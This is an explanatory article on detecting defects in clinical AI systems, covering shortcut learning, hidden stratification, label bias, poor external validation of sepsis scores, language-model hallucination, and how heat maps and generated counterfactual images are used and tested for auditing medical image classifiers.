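# Explainability methods for auditing defects in clinical AI systems

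## What is a defect in a clinical AI system, and why can a good test score hide it?

A clinical AI system is software containing a trained model that informs diagnosis, prognosis or treatment. Such systems include image classifiers, risk scores and language models. An image classifier takes a picture, such as a chest X-ray, and returns a score for each disease it covers. A risk score takes entries from a patient's record, such as age, blood results and past admissions, and returns a number meant to track the chance of an event such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection. A language model takes text or speech and writes text, such as a consultation note, a check of a prescription or an answer to a doctor's question.

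Clinical AI systems usually learn their rules from past cases rather than having them written by hand. The developer, meaning the party that builds the system and places it on the market, typically collects these cases with the right answer for each (the label). A training procedure then adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The developer tests the finished model on cases held back from training, and the score is often the main evidence that the system works.

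A defect is a property of the system that makes it less safe than it should be. Several kinds of defect barely change the test score.

Product liability law makes a manufacturer compensate people injured by a defective product, in many countries without proof that the manufacturer was careless. Under European law, a product is defective if it does not offer the safety that people are entitled to expect. American courts often consider whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Software that fully meets its specification can therefore be legally defective, while an engineering fault that never threatens a patient may not count as a legal defect. Whether the developer could have discovered the problem in time is a separate test.

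### The main defects

A model takes a shortcut when it relies on a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease. Suppose one hospital marks its X-rays with a metal tag and also treats the sickest patients. In a dataset pooled from several hospitals, the tag then predicts pneumonia, and it is much easier to detect than a faint shadow on a lung. Training does not penalise a correct answer reached this way. Some early COVID-19 detectors for chest X-rays also relied on shortcuts. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes misleading correlations that exist in the world from those created by how the data were collected. The hospital tag is the second kind, and its correlation with pneumonia disappears when the X-rays come from other hospitals.

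A system can also fail in a subgroup of patients without relying on a shortcut, because their disease is rare or hard to see. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a hip-fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The detector caught 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones and 91.1% of the 81 cervical ones, which are breaks through the neck of the thigh bone. Developers can look for such gaps by splitting their results by age, sex or scanner, but this works only for recorded attributes. Both *Revealing Hidden Failure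 Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) start from this limit.

Sometimes the defect is in the label. American health systems used a commercial risk score to pick patients for extra care, and the score predicted future medical spending as a stand-in for medical need. Obermeyer and colleagues, whose study *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits, showed that white patients had better access to care and therefore higher costs than equally sick Black patients, who were then less likely to be selected. The model predicted costs equally well for both groups, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* points out, so a test against its own label would have found nothing wrong. The evidence comes from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as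 *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes, but the mechanism does not depend on that hospital.

Other systems perform much worse at a new hospital. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic patient records, reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis score. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled the external validations, which are tests on data from sites or periods not used in training. Across 922,754 patients, the pooled AUC was 0.65, with individual results from 0.54 to 0.72. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites a wider range of external results, from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

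Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that one likely contributor was the model's use of antibiotics as an input. Doctors give antibiotics once they suspect an infection, so the score could partly reflect their own judgement. Epic's second version, which each hospital tuned on its own past patients, reached 0.82 to 0.92 in four health systems. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

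Language models have a defect of their own called hallucination, in which they generate unsupported text. For notes written from speech, *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* defines it as generated content that lacks support in the transcript of the same case. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, a model checking 213 prescriptions gave hallucinated advice on 42 of them (19.7%), mostly wrong doses and invented drug interactions. Giving the model reference knowledge about the drugs reduced the number to 10. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports on a hospital trial of software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes. Of the staff who answered its survey, 47% had come across hallucinations, some of them about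 drug allergies or blood pressure. An average score easily hides these errors, because a note with 40 statements is still 97.5% correct if one of them is an invented allergy.

### A collapsed-lung detector that sees the treatment

These categories overlap, and the best-known case in medical imaging is both a shortcut and a subgroup failure. A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. The common treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. Many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" in hospital archives therefore also show a tube. A model trained on such an archive can score well by recognising the tube.

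Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the problem when a radiologist reviewed the errors of an existing model, which had been trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no chest drain. The radiologist then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set for drains, and the team recalculated the AUC. It was 0.87 overall, close to the published figure for this kind of model, but 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one. In the test set, 80% of the pneumothoraces had a drain.

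The system fails on the patients who most need an alert, those with an untreated pneumothorax, which can be fatal. An alert adds little for patients with a drain because they have already been diagnosed and treated.

A gap like this does not by itself prove that the model relies on the tube, since patients with and without tubes might differ in other ways, such as the size of the collapse. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) partly ruled that out by comparing results on small pneumothoraces only. It tested eight foundation models, which are pre-trained on broad collections of images and then adapted to particular tasks. When only a simple final layer was trained for the task, the two strongest models cited caught about 96% of small pneumothoraces in patients with a tube, but all eight did no better than guessing in patients without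 one. Further training of the whole model helped, but the best figure given for patients without a tube was only 72%.

Newer models still rely on the shortcut found in the 2019 model, though to widely varying degrees. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models trained on X-rays paired with text, and five did better on images with drains. The exception, CXR-CLIP, was no better than chance at detecting pneumothorax on another dataset, so its result is weak evidence of robustness. For one of the six, MedCLIP, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, measured a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812. Their drain labels were questionable, however. Software had produced the labels for patients without pneumothorax, and three of the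 five images the team inspected by eye contained a drain or had a label that missed one.

Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) report a clear counterexample in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* They tested a commercial detector that scored 0.981 overall and 0.986 on patients without a drain. Its developer had trained it to report 124 separate findings, including drains, and the researchers credit this labelling for the result. This is plausible, because confusing drains with pneumothoraces improves a model's training performance less when it must report them separately. But most of the researchers worked for the manufacturer, and the test patients came from the same population as the training patients.

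### How the arithmetic hides it

In a hypothetical example, a developer tests a pneumothorax detector on 1,000 patients. One hundred have a pneumothorax, and 80 of those already have a drain.

| Patients | Number | Detector raises an alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, drain in place | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| No pneumothorax | 900 | 20 | 880 |

The detector misses 16 of the 20 patients who still need treatment, but a buyer might find its overall results acceptable. It is right about 76 + 4 + 880 = 960 patients, an accuracy of 96%. It catches 80 of the 100 pneumothoraces, and 80 of its 100 alerts are correct.

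Accuracy still doesn't reveal the defect when the treated patients are left out. The detector is right about 884 of the remaining 920 patients, which is again 96%, because the 900 people without a pneumothorax largely determine the figure. But sensitivity, the share of sick patients whom the detector catches, drops from 80% to 20%.

The AUC is less sensitive to the number of healthy patients, but it averages over the sick ones. If the developer compares both groups with the same healthy patients, the overall figure is a weighted mean:

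AUC (all) = 0.8 × AUC (drain) + 0.2 × AUC (no drain)

An AUC of 0.98 with drains and 0.70 without gives 0.92 overall. (The figures from Oakden-Rayner and colleagues do not fit the formula exactly. It would give 0.91 where they report 0.87, so the comparison groups or the share of drains must have differed somewhere in their calculation.)

More test data of the same kind would not reveal the defect. Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that test cases usually come from the same source as the training cases and contain the same false cue, so the score stays high until the model is used on patients without the cue. Suppose the invented detector is used in an emergency department where only 20 of every 100 patients with a pneumothorax have a drain. It catches 19 of those 20 and 16 of the other 80, so its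 sensitivity is 35%, even though the software has not changed.

Testing at another hospital is also less likely to expose a model's reliance on drains than its reliance on hospital tags. Doctors everywhere treat pneumothorax with drains, so the correlation may well hold at the new hospital too. A developer could find the problem within minutes by comparing results for patients with and without drains, provided that somebody had recorded which patients had one.

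### What counts as an explanation

Explanation methods give auditors another way to look for defects, by examining what the model responds to as well as how often it is right. An explanation method is any technique that produces a human-readable account of what a model's output depends on. For the pneumothorax detector, this could be an attribution map, a heat map that shows how important each part of the X-ray is to the output.

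Such a map is a post hoc explanation, meaning that software computes it for an existing model and it approximates what the model does. An inherently interpretable model needs no approximation because people can read its computation directly. The simplest case is a paper scorecard that gives two points for age over 75 and one for a fast pulse, then adds them up. The first Epic sepsis score had a similar form. It was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. It performed poorly at other hospitals, which shows that a readable formula can still be a bad one. Someone has to see the weights and recognise that an input such as antibiotics does not belong in the formula.

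Explanations also differ in scope. Delzer and Bender call a method local if it explains a single decision and global if it describes how the model behaves in general. A heat map that highlights the drain on one patient's X-ray is local, so it doesn't show whether the detector also responds to drains in other patients' X-rays. A global method might measure how strongly the output responds to drains across the whole dataset. Some techniques combine local explanations into a global one, for example by sorting thousands of heat maps into groups that look alike.

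Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes. Plausibility is how sensible the explanation looks to the person reading it. An explanation can have one without the other. If a patient has both a pneumothorax and a drain, most radiologists would be reassured by a heat map that highlights the edge of the collapsed lung. If the detector was actually responding to the drain, the map is plausible but unfaithful, and the defect is hidden from the person best placed to notice it. The opposite error is a false alarm, in which the explanation points to a shortcut the model does not use. For example, the map might highlight the drain even though the detector's score would have been the same without it.

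## What can heat maps reveal about a faulty image model?

Attribution maps are the usual first check for a shortcut in an image model. An auditor who suspects that a pneumothorax detector relies on chest drains can compute maps for a few hundred X-rays and count how often they highlight the drain. The reliability of that count depends on the attribution method, because different methods can highlight different places on the same X-ray for the same model.

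### Four ways to make a map

The simplest method is the input gradient, which *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques* traces to Simonyan and colleagues. An X-ray reaches the model as a grid of brightness values, and the model turns them into a score for each disease. The gradient is the rate at which the score would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. Software computes this rate for every pixel and displays its size:

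Sᵢ = |∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ|

Here f(x) is the score for image x, and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. Because the map drops the sign, it doesn't show whether a pixel counts for or against the disease. The map also tends to look speckled. A common remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image.

Even an averaged gradient only describes how the score responds to tiny changes in the image. Suppose a detector's score climbs from 0 to 0.9 as a drain fades in to half its real brightness, then stays flat. At full brightness the gradient is zero, although the whole score comes from the drain.

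Integrated Gradients deals with this by measuring the gradient repeatedly while the image fades in from a baseline, such as a black or grey picture:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

The baseline is x′, and α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real image). In practice the software takes a few dozen steps and averages them. If the drain's brightness runs from 0 to 1, the slope in the example is 1.8 for the first half of the way and 0 for the second. The average is 0.9, and the drain gets 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, the full score. In general, the values for all pixels add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. (SHAP, which also divides a score among the inputs, is more common for models built on patient records.)

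The weak point of integrated gradients is the baseline. A pixel that has the same value in the baseline and the image always gets zero attribution, since xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0. With a black baseline, all black pixels get zero attribution, which is a problem for pneumothorax because the leaked air shows up as black.

Grad-CAM works on the inside of the network. A convolutional network, long the standard type of image model, slides small filters over the picture, and each filter produces a grid recording where its pattern occurs. Later layers have smaller grids and respond to more complex patterns. Grad-CAM takes the grids A₁, A₂ and so on from a late layer, gives each a weight according to how strongly it affects the score, and adds them up:

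wₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂f / ∂Aₖ(i, j)

map(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ wₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

Z is the number of cells in a grid, and the maximum with zero keeps only the cells that raise the score. The map is coarse because the late grids are coarse. A 224 × 224 pixel image typically ends up as a 7 × 7 grid, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. The software stretches these 49 values over the whole X-ray, which produces soft blobs. At 224 × 224 pixels, a chest drain is only a few pixels wide, so any cell that contains it usually contains lung as well.

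Occlusion needs no access to the network's internals. The auditor covers one patch of the image at a time, usually with grey, and records how far the model's score falls. In a hypothetical example, a pneumothorax detector gives an X-ray a score of 0.90, and the auditor divides the image into six patches.

| Patch covered | What it contains | New score | Importance (0.90 − new score) |
|---|---|---|---|
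| Upper left | Edge of the collapsed lung | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Upper right | Healthy lung | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Middle left | Chest drain | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Middle right | Heart | 0.91 | −0.01 |
| Lower left | Diaphragm | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Lower right | Diaphragm | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The drain matters more than four times as much as the lung edge, and without it the detector would probably raise no alert. Covering part of the image is a small experiment on the model itself, which makes the result easier to trust than a gradient. It can still miss a shortcut. If the X-ray also carried a hospital tag, and either the drain or the tag were enough for a high score, covering only one would not change the score, and both would get an importance of zero. The model may also react to the grey square itself, because the training images contained no such squares, and not only to the missing content.

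The methods can disagree badly. *When Explanations Lie*, a tutorial from the medical imaging society MICCAI, describes a small network trained to detect pneumonia from X-rays with a bright marker in one corner for sick children and in the opposite corner for healthy ones. On one test image, occlusion placed almost all of the importance inside the marker, Integrated Gradients 57%, the plain gradient 26% and Grad-CAM 2%. An auditor using only Grad-CAM would probably have cleared the model. This result comes from a single image and a toy network, but Grad-CAM's coarse grid should be expected to miss a small object in a corner.

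### The metal tag

The hospital tag, the earlier example of a shortcut, comes from a real case that became the standard argument for auditing with heat maps. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. A model trained on pooled NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two sources, but 0.815 on patients from Indiana. Their models performed significantly worse on outside data in three of five comparisons.

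In the pooled data, the hospital was a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

The researchers trained a separate network solely to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. It correctly identified more than 99.9% of the X-rays from both sources. Its heat maps, made with a forerunner of Grad-CAM, highlighted the image corners, where technicians place a metal token before taking the picture.

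These maps explain the hospital classifier, so they show that the token can identify the hospital but not whether the pneumonia model used it. Better evidence of a shortcut came from an experiment that needed no maps. The team built five training sets of 20,000 patients with the same overall rate of pneumonia and varied only how the cases were split between the two hospitals. The model relied more on the hospital when the hospital was a stronger predictor of pneumonia. With an even split, it scored 0.739 on new patients from the same hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When almost all the cases came from Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 on new patients from the same hospitals but only 0.641 on those in Indiana.

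The token wasn't the only cue. In NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 map cells were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty, so painting over the tokens would not have fixed the problem. A network could also tell Mount Sinai's emergency department X-rays from its ward X-rays every time. The researchers found out why only by looking through the images, without a heat map. The hospital's archive stored the emergency X-rays in inverted colours.

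A heat map may be unfaithful, meaning that it marks areas that did not matter to the model's output. It may also mark the right area without showing the auditor what the model detected there. Researchers have mostly tested for faithfulness.

### Does the map reflect the model?

In the best-known test, proposed in 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained model's weights with random numbers and computed the map again. A randomised model has learned nothing, so if its map looks much like the original, the original can't describe what the trained model learned. They also tried models trained on shuffled labels. Several widely used methods produced similar maps despite these changes, according to Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*. Such maps may mostly trace structure in the picture. Chest X-rays contain many strong edges, such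 as the ribs and the outline of the heart, so a map can look anatomically sensible without reflecting anything the model learned.

In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2021), Arun, Gaw and colleagues applied the check to chest X-rays and added three more criteria. They tested eight methods on two public datasets, one for pneumothorax and one for pneumonia. A method passed the randomisation check if the randomised model's map resembled the original map no more than the maps of two different X-rays resemble each other. The table gives the pneumothorax results, scored from 0 to 1, with a network trained specifically to outline the disease as the comparison.

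| Criterion | What the researchers measured | Eight map methods | Outlining network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Agreement with the true outline of the pneumothorax | 0.024 to 0.224 | 0.404 |
| Dependence on weights | Change in the map after randomisation | Five of eight failed | Not applicable |
| Repeatability | Similarity of maps from two trainings of one design | 0.176 to 0.643 | 0.976 |
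| Reproducibility | Similarity of maps from two different designs | 0.169 to 0.487 | 0.976 |

None of the eight methods met all four criteria on either dataset. Two failed the randomisation check on the pneumonia images. Only Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative signals) and a combination of the two passed that check on both datasets.

Passing the test shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way. It does not show that the map ranks the drain and the lung edge in the right order. Guided backpropagation, for example, passed here, yet Kowsar and colleagues cite the 2018 work as evidence that its maps can fail to reflect what the model has learned.

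The localisation results are worse than they look. Arun and colleagues also tested a map that showed the same thing for every patient, the average outline of all the pneumothoraces in the training and validation data. It scored 0.142, and only one of the eight methods, XRAI, was significantly better. XRAI scores whole regions instead of single pixels. A radiologist judging by appearance would have picked it because its maps best matched the disease, but it failed the randomisation check on both datasets, so it hadn't been shown to depend on what the model had learned.

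The low repeatability is harder to interpret, because two models trained separately may rely on different parts of the image, and faithful maps should then differ.

A later test compared seven methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, with radiologists on 668 X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection. Two radiologists drew reference outlines for ten kinds of finding, and three others marked the same images independently to show how well people agree. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its overlap with the reference outlines was on average 24% lower than that of the second group of radiologists. The gap was largest for small or irregularly shaped findings, reaching 76% for lung lesions. For two of the ten findings, Grad-CAM had higher overlap than the second group.

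The most worrying result for anyone looking for shortcuts concerns "support devices", a category that includes chest drains, pacemakers and feeding tubes. The model recognised these very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map landed on a device in only about 36% of cases, compared with more than 90% for the radiologists.

Alternatively, the model may have recognised some of these patients by something other than the device. Comparisons with radiologists can't show which explanation is right, because they test the map and the model together. A map that is useful to an auditor can even score poorly in these comparisons. If a pneumothorax detector relies on the drain, a faithful map highlights the drain and loses marks for missing the collapsed lung.

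### Newer models and newer tests

The 2026 benchmark by Kowsar and colleagues avoids this difficulty because it does not use radiologists' outlines. One of its six measures removes pixels in order of their supposed importance and tracks how quickly the model's confidence falls. Another adds slight noise to the image and checks whether the map stays the same. The team applied 11 methods to three models, using everyday photographs and ten medical datasets that included CT scans, skin photographs and microscope images.

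The best method overall differed for each model. SmoothGrad came first for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, but second from bottom for ViT-Base, a vision transformer, which splits the image into patches and relates each patch to all the others. Grad-CAM came first for ViT-Base. Occlusion came first for CLIP, which has a similar architecture but was trained on images paired with text. The rankings also depended on the type of image. On CT scans with ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the worst average rank, behind a method that follows random directions and was included only as a lower bound.

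These rankings are less reliable than their decimals suggest. According to the supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, ResNet-50 put nearly all test images from two medical datasets into a single class, and some of the measures stop working when that happens. The supplement's average ranks also don't always match those in the main paper. For Grad-CAM on photographs with ResNet-50, one gives 4.50 and the other 2.67. The team left out both chest X-ray datasets and scored only images that the model had classified correctly, but an auditor most needs maps for the images it got wrong.

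Other recent work supports the finding that a method's reliability doesn't carry over from one kind of model to another. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), which covers 13 methods and eight architectures, also calls for evaluating methods separately for each architecture. On three-dimensional scans, *XIME3D* (2026) found that Integrated Gradients followed the model's behaviour more closely than SmoothGrad did. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) tested 11 models and reports that larger ones didn't consistently score better on this measure.

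The problem is worse for models that take an X-ray and answer questions in text. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) tested 11 existing methods on such models and found none consistently faithful. Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, the standard choices for image classifiers, did poorly. The paper's own method did best, so an independent group should repeat the comparison.

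An auditor should therefore test a map method on the actual model before relying on it, rather than choosing it by reputation. The test should include the randomisation check and a few images in which the important cue is known. A blank map from an untested method is poor evidence that a shortcut is absent.

### The right place without the right cue

Even a perfectly faithful heat map shows only which part of an image affected the model's output. A chest drain runs through the same part of the chest as the leaked air it removes, and both can fall within a single Grad-CAM cell. A bright spot there could mean that the model relies on the lung edge or on the drain. To tell which, the auditor needs a further test, such as covering only the drain and checking whether the score changes.

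Some cues, such as inverted colours, a scanner's contrast settings and a hospital's file compression, affect every pixel and so have no specific location. If a model relies on them, its heat map may highlight the whole image or just the lungs, where a radiologist would expect it to.

Some signals that a faulty model relies on are invisible to people. For example, networks can recognise a patient's sex or race from a brain scan, which clinicians generally can't do reliably. If a disease model exploits such a signal, its maps will highlight ordinary-looking tissue, and someone inspecting them one by one will see nothing wrong.

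Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, tackle this by replacing visual inspection with a statistical test over a whole dataset. Their method, OSCAR, compares the model under audit with two others. One predicts the same disease but comes from training data balanced for the suspected attribute, such as sex. The other predicts the attribute itself. The procedure has four steps:

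1. Compute a map for every test image with each of the three models.
2. Divide all images into the same regions and rank the regions in each image by importance.
3. Take each region's median rank over all images, which leaves one list of ranks per model.
4. Remove from the audited model's list and the attribute model's list whatever the balanced model's list can predict, then correlate what remains.

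The result is a partial correlation. A value near 1 means that the audited model departs from the balanced one towards the regions that reveal the patient's sex, and a value near 0 means no such tendency.

In the chest X-ray experiment, the researchers trained models to detect fluid around the lungs, using data skewed so that nearly all of the patients with fluid were women and nearly all of those without it were men. The partial correlation was about 0.9 for one network design and just under 0.8 for another. It fell towards zero as they added counterexamples, up to 40% of the training set. A simpler test, which measured how easily patients' sex could be read from a model's internal activity, was much less informative. Sex was almost as easy to read from the balanced ResNet-50 model (AUC 0.909) as from the most skewed one (0.924), so the test revealed little about whether a model used that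 information.

OSCAR quantifies what earlier audits judged by impression, but it can only test a suspicion that someone already has. The auditor must name the attribute, have it on record for the training images and be able to train two more models. This is feasible for a developer but much harder for a hospital that bought the finished product. The images must also be aligned so that a given region shows roughly the same anatomy in every patient. The default maps come from Grad-CAM, so any error in them affects the result. The skew in the experiment was extreme, with only 50 counterexamples among 10,000 images, and subtler shortcuts will be harder to detect.

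The method also maps the regions that contribute most to the correlation. In the X-rays, these regions were scattered across the image, and the researchers could only suggest that the shadow of breast tissue might play a part. They then tried to repair the models by reducing the influence of the suspect regions. They also tested the repair on photographs of faces, where the cues to a person's sex are concentrated in a few places. There, it raised one model's accuracy in the group where it performed worst from 21% to 75%. On the X-rays, the same measure went from 26% to 30% for one model and from 35% to 33% for the other.

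## What can generated "what if" images show?

A counterfactual image is a generated version of an input, altered just enough to change the model's output. It can help when a pneumothorax detector's heat map highlights both a chest drain and the edge of the collapsed lung. If a counterfactual image without the drain gets a low score even though the lung edge is still there, the detector was probably responding to the drain.

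Counterfactual images can also reveal cues that have no particular location, such as colour, contrast and texture. A heat map of a skin photograph may highlight the whole mole whether the classifier responds to its darkness, its texture or the number of colours in it. By comparing two generated images, one scored as benign and the other as malignant, an auditor can see the mole get darker or gain a colour.

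### How software makes a counterfactual image

The simplest way is to paint out the drain by hand in an image editor. This tests only changes someone has thought of, whereas a generative model can produce changes nobody suggested.

DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, describes one such method step by step. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator G alters images, and the discriminator D learns to tell altered images from real ones. The classifier under audit, f, stays fixed. The generator receives an image x and a target c, which is one of ten score bands from 0–0.1 to 0.9–1. Training minimises the following sum, averaged over many images and targets:

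L = L_real + 3 × L_keep + L_score

L_real = −D(G(x, c))

L_keep = |x − G(x, c₀)| + |x − G(G(x, c), c₀)|

L_score = KL(t ‖ f(G(x, c)))

Here t is the midpoint of the target band, c₀ is the band of the original image, and the vertical bars stand for the total difference in pixel values.

L_score pushes the classifier's output towards the target. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability is from another. If the target is 0.05 and the classifier gives the altered image 0.90, the term is about 2.0. If the classifier gives it 0.10, the term is about 0.02.

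L_real gets smaller as the altered image looks more real to the discriminator. Without this term, the generator could flip the score with a faint speckle that no doctor could interpret.

L_keep is the penalty for unnecessary change. Its first part penalises the generator for altering an image whose score already matches the target. The second part penalises it for failing to restore the original from the altered version. Neither part compares the altered image directly with the original, so a large change adds little to the penalty if the generator can undo it. DeGrave's team chose the weight of 3 by eye, lowering it from the 100 used in an earlier version of the technique until people could see the differences. What counts as changing an image "as little as possible" therefore depends on the chosen weight.

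Many newer generators are diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into an image in many small steps. To make a counterfactual image, the software typically adds some noise to the original and then removes it, steering each step towards the desired score. More noise allows larger changes but preserves less of the patient's anatomy. The main problem, even with sharper images, is that a realistic change isn't necessarily one that the classifier responds to.

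### COVID-19 detectors that read the lettering

Early in the pandemic, several research groups trained COVID-19 detectors on X-rays of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another, so any systematic difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated this situation with public data. They also assembled a second dataset that looked safer because all its images came from the same Spanish region.

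| | Dataset I | Dataset II |
|---|---|---|
| Source with COVID-19 cases | 408 X-rays from publications and websites, 312 of them positive | 1,596 X-rays from several hospitals in the Valencia region |
| Source without COVID-19 | 112,120 X-rays from the NIH | 96,270 X-rays from one hospital in Valencia |
| AUC on new patients from the same sources | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| AUC on the other dataset | 0.76 | 0.70 |

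The models lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing when tested on the other dataset. Nine other model designs showed a similar drop, including three that other groups had published for COVID-19. X-rays chosen for publication may show more obvious disease, which could have explained the drop without any fault in the models. To check this, the researchers counted a case in Dataset II as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, but the drop remained.

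To find out what the models might be using, the researchers trained a CycleGAN on each dataset. A CycleGAN has two generators. Here, one made negative X-rays look positive and the other did the reverse. Some of the changes made medical sense, such as cloudier lungs in the "positive" versions. But the generators also added, removed or rewrote the laterality markers, the letters that show the patient's left or right side. They changed the brightness of the image borders too, probably because the sources differed in how patients were positioned.

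The CycleGAN's objective doesn't include the classifier under audit, so its images show what distinguishes the two groups of X-rays, which is not necessarily what a particular detector uses. To check the connection, DeGrave and colleagues ran their detectors on the generated images. The AUC fell from above 0.99 to 0.14 for one dataset and 0.11 for the other, so the detectors usually assigned an altered image to the opposite class. The alterations must have covered most of what the detectors relied on, but they could also have included cues the detectors ignored.

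The researchers tested the effect of laterality markers directly by swapping them between one positive and one negative X-ray. The model's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray rose from about one in a million to 50%. For the positive one it fell only from 99.995% to about 99%, so the marker was not the model's only evidence. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Four of these raised the negative image's score more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive image's score as much.

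The researchers repeated the swap on 20 randomly chosen X-rays with markers, and it again had a significantly larger effect than random patches. Copying the patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tend to appear in the positive X-rays, also raised the score.

Finding a shortcut this way did not make it easy to remove. When the team cropped the markers out of the X-rays and retrained the models, performance on outside data did not improve, probably because the images contained many redundant shortcuts and the new models used others. Using positive and negative cases from the same hospitals and the same period helped more. A model trained on such data, with about a twentieth as many images, scored 0.80 on Dataset I, compared with 0.70 before.

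Developers of several earlier detectors had used heat maps to look for problems and reported none, but each published maps for only one to three X-rays. DeGrave and colleagues' heat maps often highlighted the markers, so the number of images examined may have mattered as much as the choice of method.

### What five skin-cancer classifiers respond to

In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) included the classifier in the generator's training, using the objective given above. That alone doesn't prevent false alarms. In the original version of the technique, the discriminator compared each altered image with real images that had received the same score. If melanomas in the data often carry some irrelevant mark, high-scoring real images often carry it too, so the generator learns to add the mark to its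 "malignant" images even if the classifier ignores it.

The researchers demonstrated this with a red dot. They trained a melanoma classifier on images without dots, so it could not have learned to rely on them. They then added a dot to every melanoma image in the generator's training data. The original technique altered the dot, which could have led an auditor to report a shortcut that didn't exist. With the revised discriminator, which compared altered images with real images of every score, the new generator left the dot unchanged. This is good evidence for the revision, although a conspicuous dot is an easier test than a subtle difference in skin texture.

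The audit covered five classifiers:

- DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic model that its creators had compared with dermatologists
- ModelDerm 2018, an academic model with a later version approved for use in Europe
- Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, two smartphone apps
- SIIM-ISIC, a smaller version of the winning entry in a 2020 competition

The generator learns from the classifier's gradients, so this method needs the model itself. That requirement is one practical limit on outside audits. The team obtained the two apps' models by unpacking the installation files, and other developers declined to share theirs.

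The classifiers had to distinguish melanoma from harmless growths that resemble it. The researchers used 20,260 dermoscopic images, taken through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin, and 889 ordinary clinical photographs. They trained a separate generator for each classifier and each type of image. They turned each selected image into a pair, with one version meant to score 0.05 and the other 0.95. Comparing the two versions with each other rather than with the original guards against changes that the generator makes to every image.

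Both versions had to fall on the correct side of the classifier's threshold. Two dermatologists also rejected images with visible flaws. The team kept an original only if its pairs passed for all five classifiers, which left 960 pairs from 100 dermoscopic images and 92 photographs.

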